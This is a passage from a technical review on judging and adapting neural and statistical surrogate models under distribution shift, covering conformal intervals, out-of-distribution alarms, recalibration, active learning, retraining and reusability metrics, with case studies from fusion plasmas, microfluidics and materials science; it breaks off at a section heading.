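Vakhshouri created a distribution shift using triangularity, a measure of how D-shaped the plasma's cross-section is. Vakhshouri trained and calibrated the surrogate on the 70% of equilibria with the lowest triangularity, then tested it on the other 11,664. Coverage fell from 90.1% on familiar shapes to 85.3% on the new ones, and the MAE rose from 0.0083 to 0.0106. Vakhshouri had predicted coverage below 85%, so the shift did less damage than expected. The shift was mild compared with Lawal and colleagues' hard shifts, which lowered average coverage to between 40% and 75%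 for the methods that always give an interval.

### Refusing to answer

Refusing to predict requires no computation, but it can make a method look better than it is. Under the hard shifts, weighted CQR refused 85% of cases on average by returning infinite intervals. Lawal and colleagues recommend always reporting the share of refusals next to the coverage, because coverage counts only the cases the method answered. Weighting led to even more refusals in the fusion study, where 99.7% of the intervals for the new shapes were infinite. In an easier test, where the old and new shapes overlapped, weighting raised coverage from 89.0% to 91.1%, and 7.7% of the intervals were infinite. That result counted as a pass, though Vakhshouri calls it a weak one.

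Refusals are more useful when they come with a reason. Vakhshouri tested a later version of the surrogate on five equilibria from real machines or machine designs, and it refused to make a prediction for any of them. Three of the five, from SPARC, ITER and NSTX, were outside the training range in magnetic field, current, size or shape, so a simple range check would have been enough to flag them.

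The equilibrium from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, passed the range checks because all 15 of its global inputs, such as the current and the magnetic field, were within the training range. But the five networks disagreed about it, with a spread of 0.053 against an alarm threshold of 0.030. The cause was the pressure profile, which gives the pressure at each depth in the plasma. At a point 60% of the way to the edge, measured by magnetic flux, DIII-D's pressure was 32% of its central value, compared with at least 59% in 95% of the training equilibria. The range checks couldn't have found this because the global inputs don't describe the profile in that detail, but the networks also received the profile itself. In the real JET equilibrium the figure was even lower, at 17%, and the tool refused that too, although the training data were modelled on JET.

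Nobody had run MISHKA on these five equilibria, so the errors of the refused predictions are unknown. The test shows that the inputs were unfamiliar, which is a good reason to refuse, but it can't show how many of the refusals were necessary.

### Running the physics code on flagged cases

A user who needs an answer for a flagged case can run it through the physics code. Vakhshouri used two scores to flag cases, the spread of the five networks' predictions and the Mahalanobis distance from the training data. The threshold for each score was its 99th percentile on control data with familiar shapes, which sets the false alarm rate at about 1% before anyone looks at the new shapes.

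The pre-registered test measured how well each score tells new shapes from old. The results were mixed, with an AUROC of 0.63 for the spread and 0.73 for the distance, where 0.5 is chance. But users mainly want to know whether a score flags the cases where the surrogate is wrong. In an analysis that wasn't pre-registered, 92% of the cases flagged by the spread had true growth rates outside their intervals, so its flags are usually right. However, the spread flagged only 2% of the new shapes, while the distance flagged 22%.

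Together the alarms flagged 22.7% of the new shapes, which were sent to the physics code. The prediction intervals contained the true growth rate for 85.3% of all the new shapes and for 92.5% of those that weren't flagged. For every 1,000 new shapes, the user ran 227 simulations. About 89 of these replaced predictions whose intervals missed the true value, out of about 147 such misses in total. The other 138 replaced predictions whose intervals already contained it. About 58 misses remained among the 773 predictions the user kept.

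Which alarm works better depends on the training data. Vakhshouri also tested a surrogate for BOUT++, a code that includes the plasma's electrical resistance, on six real equilibria. The distance alarm flagged all six, including three that the surrogate had trained on, because nearly all the training runs shared one plasma geometry. The spread flagged only the three unseen ones. For one of those three, from JET, the surrogate predicted a growth rate of 0.11, while BOUT++ gave 1.81. Six cases are too few to estimate how often either alarm is right.

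An earlier version of the study reported a rank correlation of 0.69 between spread and error. Vakhshouri later found that one of the five networks hadn't finished training when the ensemble was scored. With all five trained, the correlation on familiar cases was about zero, so the final version uses spread only as an alarm, not to set interval widths.

The physics code's answer may also be wrong. For one equilibrium, BOUT++ gave a growth rate of 0.294 and another code, PB3D, gave 0.245. Vakhshouri hasn't checked any of the results against a real plasma.

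### Running it only when the answer could change the decision

Many users only need to know which side of a limit the true value is on. Suppose a part must not exceed a stress of 100. A prediction of 80 ± 15 settles the question, but 98 ± 3 doesn't, even though its interval is narrower. The user can skip the simulation whenever the whole interval is on one side of the limit. Vakhshouri applied this rule to 42 operating points of the BOUT++ surrogate, with growth-rate limits from 0.05 to 0.45. Depending on the limit, the rule settled 43 to 98% of the points without a simulation, and none of the 289 decisions was wrong. The surrogate took about two seconds for all 42 points, and BOUT++ took about 12 hours.

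*Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing* (Tan, Rangwala and Maddix, 2026) trains a surrogate for this rule. An extra output sets the relative width of each interval, and training penalizes width most heavily where the prediction is close to the limit. Control data then set the overall scale in the usual way, so the coverage guarantee still holds. A decision made without simulation can be wrong only if the true value is outside the interval, so with 90% intervals such errors occur in at most 10% of all cases.

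On six engineering datasets, this method needed 14 to 75% fewer simulations than ordinary conformal intervals, and at most 2.4% of cases were decided wrongly without a simulation. Much of the 75% saving came from better predictions, since the training also cut the surrogate's error by about 70% on that dataset. Adding the extra penalty near the limit left accuracy similar and saved another 10 to 24% of simulations on four of the datasets. The guarantee still fails under a distribution shift, so the user also needs an alarm.

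Sending cases to the slow program doesn't always save time. Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, worked out when it does. Let r be the cost of the surrogate and g the cost of the alarm, both as fractions of the slow program's cost, and let d be the share of cases that the alarm flags. Every case pays for the alarm, flagged cases also pay for the slow program, and the rest pay for the surrogate. The average cost is

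g + d + (1 − d)r,

which is below 1 only if

d < (1 − g − r) / (1 − r).

For the fusion surrogates, g and r are close to zero, so flagging 22.7% of cases still saves about three quarters of the computing time. Thümmler and Kuroda studied a simulation of a collapsing star in which a network replaced the routine that calculates how neutrinos interact with matter. With r = 0.17 and g = 0.39, the alarm could flag up to 53% of cases before the saving disappeared. It flagged 97%, and the whole simulation ran at 0.96 times its original speed.

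The alarm flagged so many cases because the network's output at each step was part of its input at the next. Small errors accumulated until the simulation reached states 73 times as far from their nearest training cases as the training cases were from each other. A better network hardly helped. In one comparison, a network that kept the simulation running four times as long reduced the flagged share only from 99.7% to 98.1%. Even a perfect surrogate that ran instantly would have made the simulation only about 1.2 times as fast, since the routine it replaced took 17% of the running time.

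### Recalibrating on a few new cases

Recalibration needs a few labels from the target setting. To get them, the user runs the physics code on m randomly chosen cases, then computes new split conformal intervals from those cases alone. Vakhshouri did this for the new plasma shapes, with 200 random draws for each value of m. The last column gives the coverage that one draw in twenty should fall below. It is calculated from the ranks that set the interval and isn't from the study.

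| New cases labelled | Average coverage | Interval | One draw in twenty falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.5% | ±0.055 | 74% |
| 30 | 90.3% | ±0.026 | 80% |
| 100 | 90.4% | ±0.024 | 85% |

Ten cases are enough for correct average coverage, but the largest of the ten errors then sets the interval, so it is wide and depends heavily on which cases are drawn. Thirty cases halve the width. Going from 30 to 100 narrows the interval only slightly but protects against an unlucky draw. In the study, the worst 5% of the 30-case draws had coverage of about 82% or less, close to the calculated figure. Vakhshouri describes ±0.026 as close to the width for familiar shapes, but the interval in the random split was ±0.016.

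Recalibration also needs only 30 simulations. Running the physics code on every flagged case would take that many after about 130 queries, if 22.7% are flagged. But recalibration can't replace those runs, because it leaves the MAE at 0.0106 and doesn't identify which predictions are bad.

A single interval for all cases covered 94.7% of stable equilibria but only 78.4% of those with growth rates above 0.2, which a designer most needs to avoid. Setting a separate width for each range of predicted growth rates raised coverage of these unstable cases to 88.4%, as Vakhshouri had hypothesized. The intervals then varied from ±0.007 near the boundary of stability to ±0.023 for strongly unstable cases. This method needs more labels than a single interval because each range needs its own control cases.

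### Fine-tuning on cases the model chooses

Fine-tuning changes the predictions themselves, and active learning is supposed to reduce the number of labels it needs by picking the cases the model would learn most from. Vakhshouri tested both on the new shapes, using a fixed 40% of them as the test set and the other 6,999 as a pool whose labels stayed hidden until requested. The surrogate was an improved version of dataquanta's own network, again an ensemble of five. Each run started with 30 randomly chosen labelled cases, used only to set the intervals. Vakhshouri then chose further cases either at random or by the ensemble's spread, with a rule that kept the choices from bunching together, and fine-tuned the networks after each round.

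The 30 control cases have to be random because a conformal interval assumes that a new error is equally likely to take any rank among the control errors. Suppose the errors in a new family are spread evenly between 0 and 0.04. Thirty random cases give an interval of about ±0.036, which covers 90% of new cases. If choosing the cases where the networks disagree most selects only from the half with larger errors, the interval is ±0.038 and covers 95%. If the networks disagree most about the cases they predict well, the chosen cases come from the other half, and the interval of ±0.018 covers only 45%. The user can't tell which of these has happened without labels for randomly chosen cases. Fine-tuning on the chosen cases makes the interval even less reliable, because the model's errors on them are then training errors.

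*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) adds that even a fixed, random control set can lose its guarantee if it influences which cases get labelled, because those labels then affect the model. It proposes a separate control set that is not used to select cases. Vakhshouri's 30 cases meet this condition, because the ensemble's spread alone determines which cases to label next.

Guided selection saved few simulations. The MAE on the new shapes was 0.0138 before fine-tuning and 0.0122 after fine-tuning on all 6,999 labelled cases. Closing half of that gap took 107 simulations with guided selection and 119 with random selection, a saving of 10%. Vakhshouri had set 30% as the criterion, so this hypothesis failed. The surrogate already worked well on the new shapes, and even labelling the whole pool reduced its error by only 12%, so there wasn't much error for guided selection to remove.

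The results also failed a second criterion, that coverage should stay between 88% and 92%. Average coverage was 93 to 94% with random selection and 90 to 93% with guided selection, and it fell to 81% in one guided run. However, each method was repeated only three times, and the coverage of intervals set from 30 cases varies this much by chance. Guided selection passed the test of never being worse than random. It also looked better with a larger budget, where 1,000 guided simulations matched the MAE from all 6,999, but Vakhshouri hadn't pre-registered that comparison.

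The saving can be much larger when the user wants to find a boundary. Saxena and Shrivastava (2026), in *How the elastic axis folds the transonic flutter boundary*, trained a Gaussian process to predict whether an aircraft wing section will flutter, meaning that the airflow feeds a growing vibration. After 56 simulations, the model misclassified 1% of held-out cases with guided selection and 5 to 8% with random selection. Most randomly chosen simulations are far from the boundary, where the answer is obvious. In the fusion test, the aim was to lower the average error over a whole family of shapes, so useful cases were everywhere and random selection found them too.

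Saxena and Shrivastava also drew their control cases at random from the whole domain, because the guided cases clustered near the boundary. They point out that this guarantee is an average over the domain and doesn't hold along the boundary, where a designer most needs it.

### Retraining

Neither recalibration nor a few more labels will fix a fault in the model's design. The first version of dataquanta's network had an R² of 0.880 on familiar shapes, compared with 0.933 for the ensemble of simple networks. Vakhshouri traced the gap to two faults in the inputs. The grid for the input profiles had only one or two points in the pedestal, the region that matters most, and the profile values weren't scaled to a common size.

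A finer grid alone reduced the error by 4%, short of the 10% that Vakhshouri had specified. Retraining with scaled profiles as well as the finer grid reduced the error on the new shapes by a further 23%, which passed. On familiar shapes, R² reached 0.9325 and missed the criterion by 0.0005. Neither change required new labels. As the network improved, the conformal intervals narrowed from ±0.037 to ±0.025. Their coverage on familiar shapes was about 90% with every version, so correct coverage is not evidence that a surrogate is well built.

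A surrogate also needs retraining when it has learned the wrong relation for the target setting. The surrogates trained on JET-like equilibria tended to rank SPARC growth rates in reverse order, with a rank correlation of −0.52. Recalibration could give such a model intervals with correct coverage, but its rankings would still lead to the wrong designs. Vakhshouri instead trained a new model made of decision trees on 127 BOUT++ runs from SPARC and DIII-D equilibria. On SPARC equilibria left out of training, its MAE was 0.087, compared with 0.200 for always predicting the median. Its 90% intervals covered 86.4% of the SPARC cases but were wide, at about ±0.20.

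Adding the flagged cases to the training data can make a model worse. Thümmler and Kuroda collected the unfamiliar states that their star simulation had reached, labelled them with the slow routine and retrained. During the early collapse, this increased the number of steps the simulation ran before crashing from 102 to 557. After the star's core had rebounded, the same procedure made all five networks worse, and the average number of steps before a crash fell from 64 to 6. They suggest that the networks became more accurate on extreme states at the expense of ordinary ones. Held-out data from both the old and the new cases would reveal a loss of accuracy, but in this simulation held-out accuracy was a poor guide to how long a network would run before crashing, so only a full run could show whether retraining had helped.

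*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives a simple rule for when to retrain. Let P be the probability that the data have really shifted, C the cost of retraining and B the cost of keeping an outdated model. Retraining costs C, while waiting costs PB on average, so the user should retrain if

P > C / B.

If retraining takes two days of computing and an outdated model would do damage equivalent to ten days of computing, the user should retrain once the probability of a shift exceeds 20%. This assumes that retraining takes the same amount of computing whether or not it was needed, and that it fully fixes the problem. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) argues that the best schedule also depends on the model's future performance, which the paper tries to forecast. *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the old model keeps making predictions from shifted data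 until the new one is ready, so the user still needs to refuse or check flagged cases in the meantime.

### An early automatic trigger

Ali, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *fairDMS*, automated much of this for X-ray experiments, where conditions can change within hours. One of their models, BraggNN, finds the centres of bright spots in diffraction images. In one experiment, a model trained on the scans up to number 402 worked well until scan 444, when the sample began to deform and the errors grew. Their system works as follows:

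1. A neural network compresses each image to a short list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorts the images into groups.
2. For each new dataset, the system calculates a certainty, which is the share of images that belong to their group with at least 50% confidence.
3. If certainty falls below 80%, the system retrains the compressing network and the clustering algorithm.
4. To update BraggNN, the system looks for a stored model whose training images were divided among the groups in nearly the same proportions as the new ones. It fine-tunes the closest model, or trains from scratch if none is close enough.
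5. If an old labelled image is similar enough to a new one, the system uses the old image and its label for training. Otherwise it computes a new label with the slow method.

In a test on 36 successive datasets, with the groups based on the first five, certainty dropped from 97% to below 60% at dataset 23. Retraining at that point kept it high for the remaining datasets. The 80% trigger updates only the part of the system that measures similarity, not BraggNN itself. The test measured certainty rather than BraggNN's errors, so it shows that the system detected a change in the images but not that 80% is the right threshold.

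In one case study, the system delivered an updated BraggNN 92 times as fast as computing every label on 1,440 processor cores and training from scratch. A model trained partly on reused labels was as accurate on held-out images as one trained on newly computed labels. Reusing labels depends on the relation between images and labels staying the same, and on a suitable measure of similarity. Ali and colleagues had to replace the first compressing network they tried on these images because it treated a rotated spot as a different one, although rotation doesn't matter for finding the centre.

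### Choosing training cases before any query is flagged

If the user knows every future query in advance, they can choose training cases so that every query is close to at least one of them. Kumar, Saikiran and colleagues (2026) did this in *Uncertainty-guided active learning for surrogate prediction of stream-finishing wear fields* for a process that smooths metal parts by holding them in a rotating drum of abrasive grains. The part's orientation determines where it wears. They considered 696 orientations, each of which takes hours to simulate.

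They described each orientation by the averages and standard deviations of 11 geometric features over the part's surface, which can be calculated without simulation. They measured the distance from each of the 696 orientations to its nearest neighbour and set the limit at the 95th percentile of these distances, 1.21. They then picked orientations to simulate one at a time, each the farthest from those already picked, until all 696 were within 1.21 of a pick. This took 52 simulations. By their definition, every planned query was then an interpolation, so a distance check with that limit would flag none of them.

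The surrogate was still poor. On 14 held-out orientations, its average R² was 0.38 for the speed at which grains hit the surface head-on and 0.33 for their speed along the surface. Kumar and colleagues then simulated 40 more orientations in four batches, choosing those on which an ensemble of 12 networks disagreed most, and the two figures rose to 0.86 and 0.83. They didn't compare this with simulating 40 randomly chosen orientations, so it isn't clear how much choosing by disagreement helped.

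The start is weak partly because the limit of 1.21 comes from the spacing of the planned queries, not from the surrogate's errors. If the 696 orientations had been spaced more coarsely, the limit would have been larger, and fewer simulations would have been enough to call every query an interpolation. Choosing cases this way ensures that no planned query is unusually isolated, but control data are still needed to check whether the training cases are close enough together for accurate predictions.

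## Measuring whether a trained model can be reused in a new setting

A laboratory that buys a new device, or takes over a model from another laboratory, has to judge the whole model before it worries about single predictions. A *reusability metric* is a number that measures how well an existing model serves a target setting, such as the new device, without retraining. The user needs it to decide whether to adapt the model. In its simplest form it divides two errors:

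r = error on control cases from the target setting / error on control cases from the original setting.

The ratio r divides a model's mean absolute error (MAE) in the new setting by its MAE in the original one, so an r of 1 means the model works equally well in both. For example, a straight line fitted to five points of a sine curve has an MAE of about 0.03 in its original setting. If the new setting covers the same range of x but its instrument adds 0.5 to every reading of y, the line's MAE there is 0.5 and r is about 17. If the new setting is instead x = 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, the MAE is 1.28 and r is about 43. Both ratios are too high to justify using the line unchanged. In the first setting, a single label is enough to estimate the offset to within 0.05, and adding that offset to every prediction brings r back close to 1, but no constant correction does so in the second setting.

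A user without target labels can only compare inputs. *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (2026) both compares inputs and tests predictions for surrogates that model the airflow around cars. Before any training, it compares each new car's distance from the closest car in the original training data with its distance from the closest car in the new training data. It also evaluates the original model on simulated test cases from the new dataset, which requires their labels. The distance takes less computation, but it would be zero for the instrument that adds 0.5.

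The model's error in its original setting may also be unavailable. Shah (2021), in *Competence region estimation for black-box surrogate models*, considers organizations that reuse each other's surrogate models, where the developers usually keep the training data confidential. Shah defines a model's competence by how closely it reproduces the true system. For users who can run a simulator freely, Shah describes a method inspired by trust regions for finding where the model is competent. Users who can obtain only a few true values, or none, have to rely on weaker methods. With no true values, Shah's approach needs a model that outputs uncertainty estimates with its predictions.

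Ding, Wu and colleagues call the general task "model reusability evaluation" and point out that scores from small target datasets are unreliable. They propose pooling evidence from a collection of trained models and a group of data providers. A user with one model and one new device has no such pool, so the reliability of their score depends heavily on the number of target labels.

### The competence ratio

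In *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted*, Zhang (2026) developed a reusability metric of this form for microfluidics, the handling of liquids in very narrow channels. The surrogates predict the size of droplets, or of liposomes and other fat-based particles that can carry drugs, from the flow rates, channel and ingredients. Zhang, an independent researcher, tested them on six public tables of past measurements and ran no new experiments.

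The first surrogate is an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Its predictions were off by 5.3% on average on random splits of 868 droplet measurements, and by 11.0% on 64 measurements from other publications. The share of measurements that fell within its 90% conformal intervals dropped from 91% to 55%.

Dividing the model's 11.0% error on outside data by its 5.3% error on random splits gives a ratio of 2.1. But on random splits, 99.5% of the channel geometries in the test data also appear in the training data. When Zhang held out whole geometries, the error on the original dataset was 11.7%, which lowers the ratio to 0.94. The same model therefore fails or passes depending on which error is used as the baseline. The first ratio measures how far the reported accuracy misleads a user with a new device, while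 the second measures whether the outside data are harder to predict than new geometries usually are.

Zhang's *competence ratio* uses the second kind of reference:

r = error in the target setting / cross-validation error at home, holding out whole groups.

Where possible, the cross-validation groups match the planned use, so a model meant for new surfactants is tested on surfactants left out of training. Zhang counts a model as usable if r is at most 1.25, and as performing as well as in its original setting if r is at most 1. The limit of 1.25 is a convention, not derived from what users need. Zhang fixed it before seeing the results of a test on a second laboratory, so those results could not influence it.

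For the tests in the next table, Zhang set aside the target labels, fixed the model and its predictions, and only then compared the predictions with the labels. For the new surfactant, Zhang calculated the model's error in its original setting afterwards.

| Target setting | Cases | Error at home | Error in target setting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New surfactant | 87 | 7.9% | 19.8% | 2.5 |
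| New family of fluids | 40 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 1.3 |
| New device, same table | 200 | 21.8% | 109.8% | 5.0 |
| New pair of fluids | 164 | 13.6% | 25.3% | 1.9 |
| New device, same table | 109 | 13.6% | 67.5% | 5.0 |
| Second laboratory, liposomes | 57 | 39.4% | 240.4% | 6.1 |
| New lipid in drug-carrying particles | 32 | 40.9% | 32.6% | 0.8 |
| New source paper, same table | 16 | 40.9% | 35.3% | 0.9 |
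| New preparation method, same table | 348 | 40.9% | 25.4% | 0.6 |

After the surfactant and laboratory tests, Zhang predicted that new fluids, devices and laboratories would multiply the error by between 2.2 and 3.0. None of the later tests gave a result in this range. New devices increased the error much more than new fluids did, but both device tests also used fluids absent from training, so the device alone may not explain the fivefold increase.

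The last three models pass because their error in the original setting is 41%, but a particle size that is off by a quarter to a third may be useless. A large error in the original setting makes the limit easier to meet, as the liposome test shows. The surrogate had predicted size directly, and 22 of its 57 predictions were negative. Zhang refitted it to the logarithm of size, which cut the error to 43% in the second laboratory and 16.9% in the original setting. The ratio is now 2.5, a clear failure, although the same 43% would have passed against the error in the original setting before the refit.

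Random splits were also a bad way to choose between types of model. In the surfactant table, a Gaussian process had the lowest error on random splits, at 3.7%, but its error rose to 16.6% on surfactants left out of training. A random forest's error rose less, from 5.3% to 9.1%.

### A limit taken from the task

A user can avoid a lenient ratio by also asking what accuracy the application requires. In *Generalized Machine Learning Potentials for Predicting Low-Pressure Water Adsorption*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for metal–organic frameworks, which are porous crystals that could collect water from air. They wanted to reuse MACE, a general model of atomic energies and forces, to calculate the heat released when a framework takes up water.

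For one framework, MIL-160, the unadapted model predicted a heat of 90 kJ/mol, while experiments give about 52. The team fine-tuned versions of the model on different numbers of DFT calculations and checked which reproduced the experimental heat. They used the results to set two limits, an average energy error of 10 kJ/mol per simulated cell and a force error of 40 meV/Å. A little over 50 calculations of the framework with water were enough.

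Whether the unadapted model can be used depends on which quantity the user needs. Its force errors were about five times too large for the task, and its energy errors about a thousand times too large. A constant energy error cancels in the many uses that need only energy differences within one system, but not in the heat of adsorption, which compares different systems. The team found that much of the energy error was constant for a given system. They estimated this constant part from 60 labelled configurations per framework and subtracted it, which cut the average error in the heat of adsorption from 38 to 9.5 kJ/mol across 420 frameworks.

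### Judging a new setting from its inputs

Target labels cost money, so Zhang tried to identify the reliable predictions from inputs alone. One filter kept only cases close to their five nearest training cases. It kept 26 of the 64 outside measurements, and the surrogate predicted 24 of those 26 to within 10 µm, compared with 38 of the full 64. The filter kept every measurement from two publications and none from the other two, which weakens the evidence that it can identify reliable individual predictions.

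Within a single publication, distance did not reliably predict the size of the error. Its rank correlation with the percentage error was 0.79 in one publication and negative in two others (−0.27 and −0.49). A score based only on the effective channel width ranked the errors better than any of the distance scores did. The filter identified which publications resembled the training data, which helps in deciding whose data to trust but not in choosing among one device's operating conditions.

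All 87 cases with the new surfactant passed a check of feature ranges, even though the average error had more than doubled. The table includes flow rates and the surfactant's concentration, but not properties such as how quickly the surfactant reaches the surface of a forming droplet. Zhang therefore attributes the failure to a change in the relation between the recorded inputs and droplet size.

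Zhang concludes that no statistic computed without labels certifies individual candidates. These tables support this conclusion well, with one partial exception. A classifier trained to tell new inputs from old ones ranked errors within groups better than chance in 12 of 30 geometry-based splits. It needs the whole batch of new inputs at once, so it can't judge candidates that arrive one at a time.

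Inputs are more informative about whole groups. Li and colleagues found, for elements missing from the training data, that a new group can still have familiar inputs. By measuring how far a new group's inputs are from the training data, a user can at least avoid adapting a model to a setting that the data already cover.

### How many labels the new setting needs

The *measurement budget* is the smallest number of target labels needed to make the adapted model usable. Zhang estimated it on the six tables by leaving out one group at a time, such as a device or a surfactant, and training a surrogate on the rest of the table. Zhang then revealed k randomly chosen labels from the omitted group, adapted the surrogate, and measured its error on the group's other cases. Zhang repeated this for 100 random draws at each k and took the budget to be the smallest k at which the median error was at most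 1.25 times the error in the original setting.

The best adaptation method was a form of fine-tuning that keeps the existing model's predictions and adds small decision trees fitted to its errors on the new cases. The old training cases stay in the fit with a tenth of the weight, which makes the trees less likely to overfit a few labels.

| What is new | Groups | Usable within 20 labels | Labels sufficient for nine groups in ten |
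|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 33 | 94% | 5 |
| Composition | 11 | 91% | 5 |
| Laboratory or source | 29 | 90% | 11 |
| Device | 30 | 40% | More than 20 |
| All, including four other groups | 107 | 76% | More than 20 |

For the new surfactant with a ratio of 2.5, two labels cut the median error from 19.9% to 8.9%, which is within the limit of 9.8%. Twenty labels cut the error to 4.2%. A model trained only on the new surfactant had an error of 10.8% with ten labels and 6.8% with twenty. In the second liposome laboratory, however, no method reliably improved the predictions with up to twenty labels.

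The gap between chemistry and devices partly reflects the error limit for counting a group as recovered, which was lower for devices. Most of the device groups come from a table whose models are accurate in their original setting. The median error in that setting was 5.4% for the device groups, which gives a limit of about 7%, and 25.6% for the chemistry groups, which gives a limit of about 32%. Many groups counted as recovered after one label because the unadapted model was already close to the limit. In the laboratory row, 25 of the 29 groups are papers from a single compilation, so the 90% isn't strong evidence about moving a model between working laboratories.

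The chemistry figure also depends on how one treats noise. Zhang's protocol had a rule against crediting a model with an error smaller than the scatter between repeated measurements of the same condition, but Zhang didn't apply it when calculating the 94%. In two tables, the scatter was 37% and 9.5%, which is above the limit for 22 chemistry groups. Counting those groups as failures lowers the figure from 94% to 27% (9 of 33).

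The scatter estimates come from only three and four sets of repeated measurements. Most of the adapted models in those tables had errors smaller than the estimated scatter on cases they hadn't seen. Since no model can predict random noise, these few repeats probably overstate the typical scatter, and the 27% figure would then be too pessimistic. A laboratory can check this for its own data by repeating more measurements.

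Despite these doubts, knowing the type of shift helps in planning how many labels to collect. Zhang set label budgets for each type of shift using four tables and tested them on the fifth. Among the 81 groups that could recover within 20 labels, these budgets wasted an average of 4.9 labels, compared with 18.1 when always planning for 20. The budget was too small for 14% of these groups. The method also correctly identified 77% of the other 26 groups as unable to recover within 20 labels, but wrongly put 28% of the groups that did recover in that category. Using distance from the training data as well didn't produce a rule that carried over to new tables.

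### Which conditions to measure first

Active learning could reduce the number of measurements needed by choosing informative cases. Zhang tested this on the practical task of finding a condition that produces a droplet of a requested size. In the easier version, the droplet had to be within 10% of a typical size for the group. In the harder one, it had to be within 3% of an unusually small or large size, and at most a tenth of the group's conditions qualified. The table gives the average number of measurements until success.

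| Strategy | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Measure conditions at random | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Follow the unadapted model's best guess each time | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| Follow the best guess and update after every measurement | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Measure two random conditions first, then do the same | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Measure two conditions far from each other first | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Measure the two with the widest intervals first | 3.5 | 6.8 |
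| Measure one from each of two clusters first | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Measure five random conditions first | 3.8 | 8.0 |

Following the existing model's updated guesses halved the number of measurements on the harder task. But none of the rules for choosing the first two cases was reliably better than choosing them at random. The cluster rule had a tiny advantage on the easier task, but it had a similar advantage when Zhang shuffled the labels so that no rule could work. The advantage on shuffled labels didn't recur in three other shuffles, so the original advantage may be real, but the cluster rule did worse than random choice on the harder task.

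Following the model immediately beat every strategy that first used labels for preparation, because each guess is also a chance to succeed. The exception was a new laboratory, where the model's first guesses were slightly worse than random choice (following the model took 3.5 measurements and random choice took 3.2). The gain also came mostly from groups with widely spaced measurements.

This agrees with the fusion surrogate result, where guided selection saved only 10% of the simulations needed to improve predictions across a family of plasmas. This result doesn't contradict the large saving for the flutter boundary, where the useful cases lay in one narrow region. Zhang's target sizes were also in particular regions, but the rules for choosing the first two cases ignored the target.

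### When to stop adapting

After the first measurements, a laboratory could keep updating the old model, stop updating it, switch to a model trained only on the new labels, or pay for a full recalibration of the surrogate. Zhang looked for a rule that would choose between these options. One of the quantities Zhang tried is the *bias ratio*:

bias ratio = |average residual| / standard deviation of the residuals.

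Zhang calculates the residuals from logarithms, so they measure proportional errors. The sine example uses residuals without logarithms. When the instrument adds 0.5, the residuals at the five training points average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so the bias ratio is about 13. Between x = 1.5 and x = 3, the residuals average −1.28 with a standard deviation of 0.94, so the ratio is 1.4. A high ratio means that the errors are similar in sign and size, so a few labels are enough to correct them.

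*Innovative methodology for flexible monitoring of various bioprocesses* applied existing models, which estimate concentrations from scattered laser light, to a cell culture with a new growth medium and cell line. The predictions followed the rise and fall of glucose and lactate, but with average offsets of 2.5 grams per litre for glucose and 0.8 for lactate.

With two labels per group, the bias ratio had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the improvement from fine-tuning, while two measures that used no labels had correlations close to zero. Yet the bias ratio didn't help Zhang decide when to stop. When a full recalibration was counted as five or ten measurements, the best rule took 3.32 measurements on average, compared with 3.31 for always continuing. Perfect hindsight would have saved about half a measurement. On the harder task, with four labels available, it would have saved up to 1.4,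 but no rule achieved either saving.

Continuing to update the model also helps if the instrument drifts. To simulate drift, Zhang multiplied all the labels in a group by 0.8 or 1.2 and tested a model that had been refitted to every original label in the group. Without drift, this model needed 1.2 measurements. With drift and no further updates, it needed 7.3 or 5.8. The ordinary surrogate, updated after every measurement, needed 3.2 with either factor.

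These replays can use only conditions that somebody has already measured, and every requested size was available in the group. A real laboratory will sometimes ask for a droplet that its device can't make. Always continuing would then waste measurements, so it also needs a limit on how many to make.

### Letting trust steer the search

Feng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, make the model's reliability part of the choice of experiments. Their system starts from a set of labelled experiments in one setting, and repeatedly revises which types of model it relies on:

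1. Several types of model predict each experiment, using versions fitted without that experiment.
2. The system gives each type a weight according to how much its predictions contribute to the combined accuracy. Many types get no weight.
3. For each new candidate, it combines the disagreement among the remaining models with the typical size of their errors. The result is the candidate's trust.
4. It chooses the next experiment from the predicted performance and the uncertainty, with trust adjusting how strongly uncertainty attracts the search.
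5. It adds the new label and starts again.

This is the full design. In the search tests, an ensemble fitted to resampled data supplied the predictions and the disagreement.

Combining models clearly improved predictions. On eight published materials datasets, replacing the weighted combination with the best single model lowered the accuracy score by 5 to 40%. There is less evidence that combining models helped with searching. The team tested this by hiding the labels in two datasets and counting how many experiments each method needed to get within 0.1% of the best result.

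| Search | SPARC | Gaussian process | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxide catalysts that dissolve slowly | 66 | 113 | 126 |
| Polymers that produce hydrogen | 16 | 39 | 76 |

Each number comes from a single search, so luck with the starting experiments could explain part of the difference. Feng and colleagues describe the results as case studies. The comparison is also between whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of trust.

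They then used the system in an automated laboratory that makes catalysts for splitting water. The aim was a low overpotential, the extra voltage the reaction needs. Of 11 experiments the system chose, 8 gave overpotentials below 300 mV, compared with 18 of the 125 earlier ones. The best reached 242 mV. This is good evidence that the system found promising catalysts, but no other method was choosing experiments alongside it, and any reasonable model trained on the first 125 results might have improved on them.

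Zhang's results are less favourable to this idea. On the harder task, a search that took the width of the surrogate's intervals into account needed 5.9 measurements, slightly more than the 5.7 needed when following the best guess. But Zhang's surrogates had already learned from a related setting and searched a small group for a requested value, while SPARC searched a large pool for the best candidate. Exploration is more useful in a search for the best candidate, because a poor early model can keep the search in the wrong region.

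Feng and colleagues also looked for labels that might be wrong, using checks separate from trust. When they repeated the suspicious measurements, the results changed by 76 mV on average, compared with 27 mV for similar measurements that hadn't looked suspicious. Three large changes accounted for most of the difference. One such error could decide the result of a reusability metric based on five or ten labels, so the most surprising measurement is worth repeating.

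### Scores that predict the benefit or cost of transfer

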